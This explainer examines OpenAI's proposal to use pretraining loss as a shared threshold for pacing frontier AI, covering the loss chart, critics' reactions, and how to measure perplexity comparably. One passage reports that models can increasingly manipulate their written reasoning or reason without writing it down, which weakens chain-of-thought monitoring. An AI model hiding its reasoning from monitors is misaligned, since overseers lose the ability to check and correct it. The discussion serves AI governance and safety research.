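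Loss also stays usable for longer than most benchmarks. Pachocki notes that testing GPT-2 or GPT-3 on today's benchmarks would be of little use, and that scores on earlier tests were close to perfect by the time of GPT-4. However, a developer can measure the loss of all these models on the same text. The ECI solves the same problem by linking many benchmarks statistically, which requires more data and more assumptions.

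He also expects loss to remain meaningful when AI does more of the research. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki writes that loss could be a shared benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". If AI researchers found a much more efficient training method, the next model's loss would show the gain even if its compute did not.

In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki attributes AI progress over several years mainly to larger computers and observes that algorithmic advances tend to go along with access to compute. But a trigger applies to one model at a time, and a trend over several years is a poor guide to a single model.

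The last part of his argument concerns oversight. OpenAI mainly uses chain-of-thought monitoring to check whether its models behave well. The company tries not to train on the written reasoning directly, so that models have no incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki wrote in the September essay that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and, with better pretraining, can solve more problems without writing anything down. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI researchers reported on November 10 that this last ability increases as loss falls, although they called loss an imperfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor.

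This gives Pachocki a reason to limit loss that does not depend on any particular dangerous ability. If models with lower loss can do more hidden reasoning, a limit on loss also limits how far they can exceed what monitoring tools can handle. However, loss reflects only one of the three causes he lists. RL could make a model better at manipulating its written reasoning without changing the loss of its base model.

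### The two parts of the proposal

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in models with a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them today. Before anyone uses such a model, he wants the leading developers to have agreed on how to evaluate it, what to disclose, and how to look for holes in safety cases as an attacker would. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

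The other part of the proposal is a set of "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They could then continue to the next limit, which would have its own milestone. Further progress would therefore depend on safety research, whereas an ordinary pause ends on a set date even if researchers have learned nothing.

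The shared testing standards are, in effect, due by the first use of a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 range. Pachocki gives no starting date for the limits and does not propose 0.70, or any other value, as the first of them. He also does not specify the "other measurements". As 日本時事新聞 points out, he does not say who would verify the figures or what would happen to a company that broke its commitment. In September he had been more definite about enforcement, naming outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies as possible enforcers of mandatory safety standards.

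The milestone for lifting a limit needs to be defined as carefully as the limit itself. A developer waiting at a limit would want to announce that it had a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and its competitors would want to know whether the new method detects misconduct that a capable model is trying to hide. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone can soon produce strong evidence that continuing is safe, even if it is. If he is right, the first limit would either last a long time or be lifted on weak evidence.

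### OpenAI's values and the abilities attached to them

The held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase is a sensible test text because a model is less likely to have seen private code on the internet, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. 日本時事新聞 lists all 14 values from OpenAI's chart and the abilities the company attached to some of them.

| Date | Model | Loss | Ability named by OpenAI |
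|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Better answers after reasoning first |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Practical programming |
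| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Expert cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solving a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | |
| Not yet reached | | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects but cannot name |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI did not specify in its chart which one it meant, but in September it had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, for the case with a smooth external force. The company used about 10,000 agents running on an internal model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

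Loss fell by 0.020 in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by 0.127 in the 11 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted straight lines to the losses of all the released models and estimated that the recent rate of decline was about seven times the earlier one.

The abilities match loss less closely than the table suggests. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, and a year later the models that OpenAI describes as practical programmers had 0.871. A difference of 0.005 can hardly explain the new ability, so most of it must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. The evidence for a link is stronger in mathematics. Pachocki reports that when OpenAI tested models internally on unsolved problems, groundbreaking results began to arrive in quick succession once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But that model may also have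 had improvements other than its lower loss.

### The warning about 2027

Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see a similar run of discoveries, perhaps as early as 2027. The concern is a feedback loop in which a model that is good enough at research finds better pretraining methods, and the next base model has a lower loss, is better at research, and finds further improvements. Developers would then have less time between one level of ability and the next, and compute would be a poor indicator of which level they had reached.

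OpenAI's account of 2026 supports part of this story. Pachocki writes in a footnote that most of the year's acceleration came from long-running research and investment in compute, and only part from automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. According to a separate OpenAI report from November 18, which 日本時事新聞 also describes, people had come up with every idea that the pretraining staff considered important for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of the staff had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant, and some credited it with key insights.

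This is evidence that AI has begun to help, over two models released two months apart, but not that it can produce a run of discoveries by itself. Such a run is also easier to start in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof with little compute, than in AI research, where a new pretraining method may work in small experiments and fail in a large run that takes weeks. The evidence supports 2027 only as a possibility, which is how Pachocki presents it.

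OpenAI could reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 soon even without such a run. The internal model is 0.032 above the top of that range, which is less than the 0.045 drop between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. At the average rate since February 2026, about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. That rate comes from only five released models and may not last. If it holds, developers have until early 2027 to agree on the shared testing standards that Pachocki wants in place by then.

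### The weaknesses he concedes

Pachocki concedes that loss is hard to compare between developers, has no direct connection to any task, does not reflect gains from post-training and contains an unknown amount of noise. Each of these problems matters more when loss is used to set a limit than when it is plotted on a research chart.

Loss per token is hard to compare across developers because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with the negative logarithms of their token probabilities adding up to 900 for each. If one model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside the range that Pachocki warns about. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to it.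 Several OpenAI employees replied that their company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. Davidmanheim answered that a company acting in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why a rule needs correcting.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own chart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. The new method generally produces fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the chart would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and part of the flat stretch would be an artifact.

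Loss is not tied to performance on particular tasks, as the gap of 0.032 between OpenAI's internal model and a loss of 0.70 illustrates. A model could close the gap by giving every correct token a probability about 3 percent higher, which might make little difference to anyone. It could also close it by raising the probability of the correct token from 10 percent to 50 percent on just the one token in fifty that needs real reasoning. Both models would have the same loss, but the second would have learned something important. A developer could tell them apart only by looking at individual tokens or testing the models on tasks.

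Post-training is the most serious gap. GPT-4o and o1 have the same value in the table, although o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model and could solve problems that GPT-4o could not. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports the essay's point that written reasoning does not lower a model's loss. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

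A limit in those years would have worked badly. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at a loss of 0.88, OpenAI could have released every model in the table up to GPT-5.2 except GPT-4.5, a large base model. The permitted models would have included o1, o3 and GPT-5, which brought most of the new reasoning ability. A limit for 2027 might work better because pretraining is improving quickly again, but nobody can be sure that the next big advance will come from pretraining. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to detect advances from other sources, and he has not described them.

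The noise is hard to judge because OpenAI has little held-out code to measure on. The values for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lie within 0.007 of each other, which is too close to rank the models reliably. An error of 0.02 would be more than half the distance from the internal model to 0.70. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the whole curve might be a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely. Noise of a few thousandths cannot explain a fall of 0.127 in 11 months, so if the acceleration is an artifact, the error behind it must be systematic. A developer close to a limit could still gain or lose months of work from much smaller errors.

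### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

In September, Pachocki had already called for a slowdown in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared standards existed. The strongest reason he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that defenders need them to secure computer systems against other AI. OpenAI was directing its research toward automating AI research because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. The November proposal partly addresses the fear of falling behind, because a company can stop more easily if its competitors stop at the same point.

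Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related proposal the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Pachocki links to when he explains why shared safety measures are urgent. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with outside evaluators working inside the companies and having the same access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

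Pachocki and Amodei differ on what should set the pace. According to 日本時事新聞, Amodei thinks it is best to define stages by what observers find AI can do and how safe it is. He distinguishes this from restrictions on ingredients such as compute and training methods. Loss fits neither description well. It is a result of training, so a company cannot get around a loss limit simply by using compute more efficiently, but it does not measure whether a model can break into a network or deceive its developers. Pachocki's limits would therefore be easier to state as a number than Amodei's stages, but less directly tied to the danger both men want to control.

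Altman connected the essay to the White House accord. He wrote that AI companies had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for making their systems safer, and he thought a discussion about perplexity could further those goals. The commitment he describes is looser than Pachocki's, since a company can help set standards without agreeing to stop at any particular point.

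### First reactions

Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time and hoped the field would agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wanted other companies to publish their figures too. She considered perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on under many possible pacing arrangements. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was less sure it was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, thanked the company and remarked that it had shared more than Anthropic had at that point. Kaplan then published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, along with his reservations about using loss as a limit.

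Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. This is a serious problem for whoever chooses the first limit. OpenAI could match abilities to the chart's values only afterwards, and Pachocki admits he cannot say which will come next. But the same uncertainty affects compute thresholds, and it can also be a reason to set a limit before the unknown abilities arrive.

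Stein-Perlman rejected the approach more completely. He expects that developers could easily keep a model within a limit by deliberately worsening its loss while hardly reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately worsening loss on a known dataset would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that a company waiting at a limit can keep improving its algorithms. Anyone who ignored the limit, or stole the accumulated research, could then use all of it at once. He would rather cap companies' compute or require delays before they deploy new models.

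Unlike Pachocki's limits and the laws' thresholds for individual models, a cap on a company's total compute would restrict its experiments as well as its training runs. But the company could still build a more dangerous model whenever its researchers found a way to do so within the cap, and Pachocki expects AI to help them find such ways.

Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosure and urged every leading developer, including Google, to follow. He thinks loss leaves out at least half of what matters because it covers only pretraining. He would accept figures that outsiders cannot yet compare between companies, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most at first. Such figures would be enough to show whether progress is speeding up, but not to set a common limit, which requires a loss of 0.70 to mean the same at every company.

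## Computing a perplexity that several developers can use

Before calculating its loss, a developer has to choose the test text, how to feed it to the model, which version of the model to test and the unit of the result. Several of these choices can change the result by more than 0.032, the difference between the loss of OpenAI's internal model and 0.70. A common limit would therefore require developers to make the same choices.

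### Choosing the test text

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure loss on their own code. Code is a demanding test, but Toby Ord pointed out that recent models' training emphasizes it more, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from deciding how much code to include. If a developer triples the share of code in its training data and cuts the share of novels, a chart of loss on code will show the improvement on code but miss any decline on novels.

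Ivanov tested whether this matters, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured their base models' loss on three mixes of data (web text, code and miscellaneous), each made up of three datasets. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and the choice of mix hardly affected his main estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed loss. Correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker.

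This is good evidence that the choice of text does not overturn the broad ranking of models, but weaker evidence about any single model. When models differ this much in size, the largest will usually do best on almost any text, and the correlation can be strong even if individual models are off by a few hundredths, which is a large error for a limit. Ivanov's data also cannot show how OpenAI changed its own training mix between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could largely answer Ord by publishing both models' losses on ordinary prose.

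Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, were more skeptical of a fixed test text. They trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, combining data and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they ruled out comparing the models by loss on one dataset. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, although the scores were noisier than loss.

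However, a model is best at predicting the kind of text it trained on. The 2019 data consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 data came from much larger collections that developers had filtered for usefulness. On a test text made of Reddit-linked pages, a model trained on the 2019 data might have the lower loss even if the other model answered more questions correctly. Patel and Han found that better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model designs 3.7-fold, so the main source of progress at that scale also makes loss hard to compare. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which can absorb more text of mixed quality.

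A sensible test would report the loss separately for each of several kinds of text. If the loss on code fell by 0.05 and the loss on prose stayed the same, a reader would suspect a change in the mix of training data.

The developer must also choose between private text, which outsiders cannot check without access, and public text, which anyone can use, including for training. Ivanov avoided testing models on text they had been trained on by collecting text that appeared after all their knowledge cutoffs. This works only once, because the next generation of models may train on that text. He published his code but, for copyright reasons, not the text, and rerunning his collection scripts may not produce exactly the same data.

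A fixed text such as OpenAI's keeps perplexity values comparable over several years, but it gradually becomes less like current code, and copies of it may leak into training data. Replacing the text solves both problems, but the old limit then has to be converted to an equivalent limit for the new text.

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 on the old text and 0.92 on the new one, and a stronger model has 0.76 and 0.89. Adding the first model's difference of 0.12 converts a limit of 0.70 on the old text to 0.82 on the new one. Extending a straight line through both models' losses converts it to 0.845. The two conversions differ by 0.025, and no model near the limit exists yet to test which is right.

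### Removing text the model has seen

The developer next searches the training data for passages that also occur in the test text. Searching for exact matches, such as any identical run of 50 characters, finds straightforward copies but misses copied functions whose variables have been renamed. Private code needs this check too, since programmers often copy open-source libraries into a company's codebase.

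A small amount of memorized text lowers a model's average loss substantially. If a model has a loss of 0.80 on new code but has memorized 5 percent of the test and has a loss of 0.05 on that part, its average loss falls to about 0.76, a larger drop than the one from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

One sign of the problem is a larger gap between small and large models than their sizes can explain, because large models memorize more. Taylor and McCoy measured the perplexity of 18 open models on WikiText-2, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. Llama 3.1 had a perplexity of 6.40 with 8 billion parameters and 2.82 with 70 billion, a difference of 0.82 in loss. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, and the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a difference of only about 0.09 for two such models. That law describes different text and tokens, so the figures need not match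 closely, but a difference nine times the predicted one suggests that the larger model had memorized part of the test.

Another check is to compare the loss on files written before the model's training cutoff with the loss on similar files written afterwards. If the loss is much lower on the older files, the model has probably seen some of them. Memorization lowers the measured loss, which brings a developer closer to a limit than its model's real skill would. A developer therefore has good reason to look for memorized text, but it may also be tempted to remove too much and keep only the hardest passages.

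### Context, format and checkpoint

A model predicts a token better when it can see more of the preceding text. Suppose a developer splits a text into pieces, and the model's loss averages 2.0 on the first 100 tokens of each piece and 0.8 on the rest. With pieces of 1,000 tokens, the average loss is 0.92. With pieces of 250 tokens, the same model has to start afresh four times as often, and its average loss on the same text is 1.28.

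Developers should agree on this length in bytes, since tokens cover different amounts of text in different models. Taylor and McCoy used llama.cpp, an open-source program that tests models on pieces of 512 tokens by default. They probably kept that setting, since all but one of their token counts are multiples of 512. If so, each piece contained about 12 percent less text for the Mixtral models than for Llama 3, because the Mixtral models split WikiText-2 into 14 percent more tokens. Correcting the final score for the number of tokens does not remove that disadvantage.

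According to oaoage, Anthropic's response to Pachocki also says that the format of an evaluation can change the loss. With code, the developer has to decide whether to show the model each file's name, what order to put the files in, and whether to include related files. Many models also predict worse when a text doesn't start with a special marker.

Mistakes of this kind tend to show up as a result that doesn't fit the others. In Taylor and McCoy's test, Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, had a corrected perplexity of 8.81, worse than the 8.08 of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Taylor and McCoy suspected an inefficient design. They ruled out numerical precision as the cause by repeating the test at higher precision, which changed the perplexity by only 0.1 percent. But a formatting error or a fault in how the software ran that model would have looked much the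 same.

The developer must also choose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Pretraining has no clear end point. In the last part of a run, developers usually make smaller and smaller changes to the parameters, which lowers the loss noticeably, and many also switch to better text and worked solutions. A checkpoint from before this phase makes the model look weaker than the one the company goes on to use. The natural choice is the checkpoint from which post-training begins, and the company's training records would show whether the reported loss came from it.

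Testing the post-trained model instead would be misleading. Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns, so a post-trained model may have a higher loss on ordinary text than its base model even though it is much more useful. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training also made the model's probabilities a less reliable guide to whether an answer was right.

### Correcting for different tokens

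The developer can now add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities. With natural logarithms, the total is in units called nats. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the usual loss, which depends on how the developer splits text. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this, because every developer's copy of the test file has the same size:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (0.693 × number of bytes)

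The factor 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and converts nats to bits. The table shows the formula applied to two models evaluated on the same 1,000-byte text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Total loss in nats | 250 | 240 |
| Bits per byte | 0.361 | 0.346 |

Model B has the higher loss per token but predicts the text better. It makes fewer predictions, and each is harder because it covers more text. A limit of 1.10 per token would stop the developer of model A but let the developer of model B continue, even though model B is better.

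Taylor and McCoy's Weighted Perplexity Benchmark makes an equivalent correction but keeps the familiar scale. They take Llama 3's way of splitting text as the standard and spread each model's total loss over the number of tokens that Llama 3 would use:

corrected perplexity = (raw perplexity)^(n_B / n_A)

Here n_B is the number of tokens the tested model uses and n_A is the number Llama 3 uses. Llama 3 splits WikiText-2 into 288,768 tokens and Mixtral 8x7B splits it into 328,704, so n_B/n_A is 1.138. Raising Mixtral's raw perplexity of 4.104 to the power of 1.138 gives 4.99, an increase of 21.6 percent.

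| Model | Tokens | Raw perplexity | Corrected perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | 6.26 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.40 | 6.40 |

Mixtral appears clearly better than Gemma before the correction and slightly worse after it. Qwen and Llama also swap ranks. For Mixtral, the correction adds 0.195 to the loss, close to the 0.225 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's chart. The losses were measured on different texts, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale. Still, nobody could enforce a limit on uncorrected figures from several companies.

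Bits per byte is the simpler unit for a shared rule because it does not depend on one company's tokens. Neither correction is perfect, because the usual test counts only the standard way of splitting text into tokens. A model could produce "chocolate" as one token or as two shorter ones, and its true probability for the text is the sum over all possible splits, so the test slightly understates it. Cao and Rimell proposed calculating that sum in 2021, but this takes far more computation.

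Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may ignore the change of tokenizer at GPT-4o, and the formula also shows how much this could matter. If the new tokenizer, o200k, produces 2 percent fewer tokens for OpenAI's test code than the old one, cl100k, then GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.886 on GPT-4's scale. The improvement between the two models would be 0.027, not 0.009.

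A switch to shorter tokens could create a false acceleration, but the recent acceleration is probably real. Such a switch would explain the whole drop from 0.888 for GPT-5.2 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra only if the later model split the same code into 17 percent more tokens. Differences of nearly that size exist between companies, as Mixtral shows. But OpenAI would have had to adopt much shorter tokens, which make a model slower to run, and then forget to correct for them.

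### Why OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves differ in height

Kaplan warned that OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and units for their loss curves, so readers can compare only the curves' shapes (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). For example, GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's chart, and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's. If these are losses per token, GPT-6.2 Astra typically gave the correct token a probability of 47 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 gave it 79 percent, but this difference is not evidence that Claude predicts text better.

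The difference in units alone could explain the gap. If OpenAI's tokens covered an average of 3.2 bytes of code, a loss of 0.761 per token would equal 0.237 per byte. Differences in the test code could also explain it, since a codebase full of generated files and repeated patterns is easier to predict than one in which every file does something new. Given only these two figures, either company could be ahead.

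Even the slopes depend on the unit. If a different unit turned 0.761 into 0.237, it would also turn OpenAI's recent decline of 0.156 a year into 0.049, with no change in the models. Percentage changes and the date at which a curve bends don't depend on the unit, and that date is perhaps the most useful thing to compare while companies keep their test texts private.

To compare perplexity across companies, each company would have to run its models on the same files and report bits per byte. This takes little compute compared with a training run. The obstacle is agreeing on which files to use and who may see them.

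### Noise and the unknown floor

A model's loss varies widely from one file to the next, so a small test text may be unusually easy or hard to predict. Suppose the losses of individual files have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 1,000 files of similar length, the standard error of the average is just under 0.01. Reducing it to 0.002 takes 22,500 files. The number of files matters more than the number of tokens because tokens in the same file tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict. A developer that treats every token as independent will report a standard error that is much too small.

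This kind of error matters most when companies use different texts or when a new text replaces an old one. If everyone uses the same files, every model is tested on the same easy and hard passages, and most of the error cancels out. Some uncertainty remains because two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different losses.

Noise in a loss measurement can be expressed as an amount of time. In the fit by Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss was falling by 0.022 a year before February 2026, so an error of 0.01 corresponded to more than five months of progress. At the recent rate, the same error corresponds to about three weeks. A measurement of a given precision therefore dates progress more precisely when progress is fast.

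A more basic problem is that nobody knows the floor for the loss on OpenAI's code, meaning the part that no model can remove. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports Pachocki's caution that a tiny drop in loss may bring a large gain in ability when a model is close to the floor. If the floor were 0.30, going from 0.761 to 0.70 would remove 13 percent of the loss that a model could still eliminate. If it were 0.60, the same step would remove 38 percent. Two texts may have different floors even if a model has the same loss on both, so the same limit could be much stricter for one than for the other.

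### What a low average can hide

Even a perfectly measured loss is an average, and Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that an average can hide a complete failure. Their result covers Transformers, the design behind most language models, with the usual ways of marking each token's position. They consider a simple task in which a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones.

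Suppose the model copies some string correctly at any length and always gives the right symbol a probability of at least 1 − γ. Veličković and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, there is another string at every sufficiently large length that the model copies wrongly with a loss below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If γ is 0.01, the model can fail with a loss barely above 0.01.

For example, a model that gives 0 a probability of 99 percent at every position will get the last symbol wrong in a string of 999 0s followed by a 1. The loss on that symbol is 4.6, but it adds less than 0.005 to the average over 1,000 positions. The proof rests on an earlier result that such models respond almost identically to long inputs that differ very little. Veličković and colleagues saw the expected pattern in a small model they trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew longer, the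 losses on the two strings converged while the chance of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed.

This matters less for a threshold than the title suggests. The proof shows that such strings exist, but not that they are common in a large and varied test text. It also concerns a model that is worse than its loss implies, which under a limit would lead to a false alarm rather than a missed danger. The problem does apply to long programs, where one token in a thousand may determine whether the code works. In 2025, Fang and colleagues proposed LongPPL, an alternative that averages over only the tokens that depend on distant text and would be less affected.

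Their analysis of confidence raises a more serious problem for a perplexity limit. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right 70 percent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 70 percent. Its loss is 0.61. Another model is right 75 percent of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 95 percent. Its loss is 0.79, because each confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. The more accurate model has the higher loss, so a limit could stop the less accurate model but not the more accurate one.

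Veličković and colleagues looked for such cases among the checkpoints of a model learning to tell whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. Differences between the training and test data were a key cause. A company's private code, with its own conventions, may differ from a model's training data in the same way. Reporting how often the model's most likely token was correct, alongside the loss, would help reveal overconfidence.

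### Models that do not predict the next token

The procedure assumes that a model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Text diffusion models, by contrast, commonly start with every token hidden and fill in the text over several steps, in almost any order. Google presented an experimental text diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025.

Developers usually cannot calculate the exact loss of such a model, but they can calculate an upper bound by hiding a random share of the tokens, scoring the model's guesses and taking a weighted average over many repetitions. If the bound is 0.74 and the true loss is 0.69, an honest developer will report that its model has not reached a limit of 0.70, although it has. A rule that covers these models would need a stricter limit for them or a different test.

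Some other designs cause less trouble. A model that reads bytes directly fits easily into a rule written in bits per byte. If a model can do a variable amount of internal computation before each prediction, its loss depends on how much the tester allows, so the rule has to specify that amount.

A perplexity threshold is harder to apply when a developer mixes RL into pretraining from an early stage, because the developer may never have a base model to test. Every checkpoint would reflect some RL, and RL can raise the loss on ordinary text while making the model more capable.

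## Which measure follows dangerous capability more closely

However precisely they are measured, loss and compute are useful as triggers only if dangerous abilities tend to appear as loss falls or compute rises. Most of the evidence is about general ability rather than danger, and the relationship between these measures and ability changed once developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

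### Base models before large-scale reinforcement learning

A large model early in training and a small model late in training can have the same perplexity after very different amounts of compute. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared saved checkpoints of six OPT models, open models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens. Whatever their size, checkpoints with the same perplexity were improving on largely the same tokens and did about equally well on 74 multiple-choice tasks.

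The likely reason is that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order. Xia and colleagues generated text to which the smallest model gave a higher probability than a much larger one did. The text was grammatical and meaningful, but it used words in very unlikely ways and often bore little relation to the real world. All the models at first learned to give such text a higher probability. The larger ones later learned that it was unlikely, but the smallest did not. Perplexity roughly indicates how far a model has progressed through this sequence.

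Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. By the usual formula, the smallest model took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train and the largest about 4.8 × 10^23. The scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a higher score. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, gave much the same curves.

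Four of the 12 tests, two collections of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems, followed a different pattern. The models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. Other researchers had suggested that such sudden starts come from marking answers as right or wrong. Du and colleagues also scored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the sudden start remained. This supports Pachocki's concern that a lower loss may bring abilities that weaker models show no sign of, but it doesn't justify any particular threshold, because the 2.2 figure applies only to that mix of text and tokens.

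Loss predicts ability better than compute in these experiments partly because it reflects how well a developer used the compute. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with four times the parameters, trained on a quarter of the text, takes the same compute but has a predicted loss of 1.98. That difference is more than half the reduction in loss that a tenfold increase in compute would bring.

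However, both teams kept the training text and tokens the same, whereas rival companies use different ones. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 public models from different organizations, measuring loss per character to remove the effect of different tokens. Average scores on 12 benchmarks rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. So the relationship also holds between developers, at least for base models.

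All of this research is out of date in one important respect, because it tested models before RL added much to their abilities. Research on finished models has mostly used predictors other than loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to forecast how well models do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The inputs included compute, release date, a composite of benchmark scores and ratings from human judges, but not loss. The leading companies kept their models' losses secret until November 2026. Ivanov's study of open reasoning models found that ability keeps rising at a fixed loss. The earlier experiments could not have shown this because they held the training method constant.

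### A limit that stops the weaker model

Kaplan's post of December 4 is the best public evidence on finished models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit. The table gives the losses and AECI scores that 机器之心 reports from the post, along with Epoch AI's own score and 90 percent interval for each model. The losses are comparable only within each company.

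| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 (124–131) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 (141–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (145–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 (135–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed by the scale) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 (130–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 (140–143) |

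A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but not o3, at 0.902. Yet o3 was more capable, scoring 12 points higher on Anthropic's index and 9 points higher on Epoch AI's, where the two models' intervals are far from overlapping. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 9 points is about eight months of progress.

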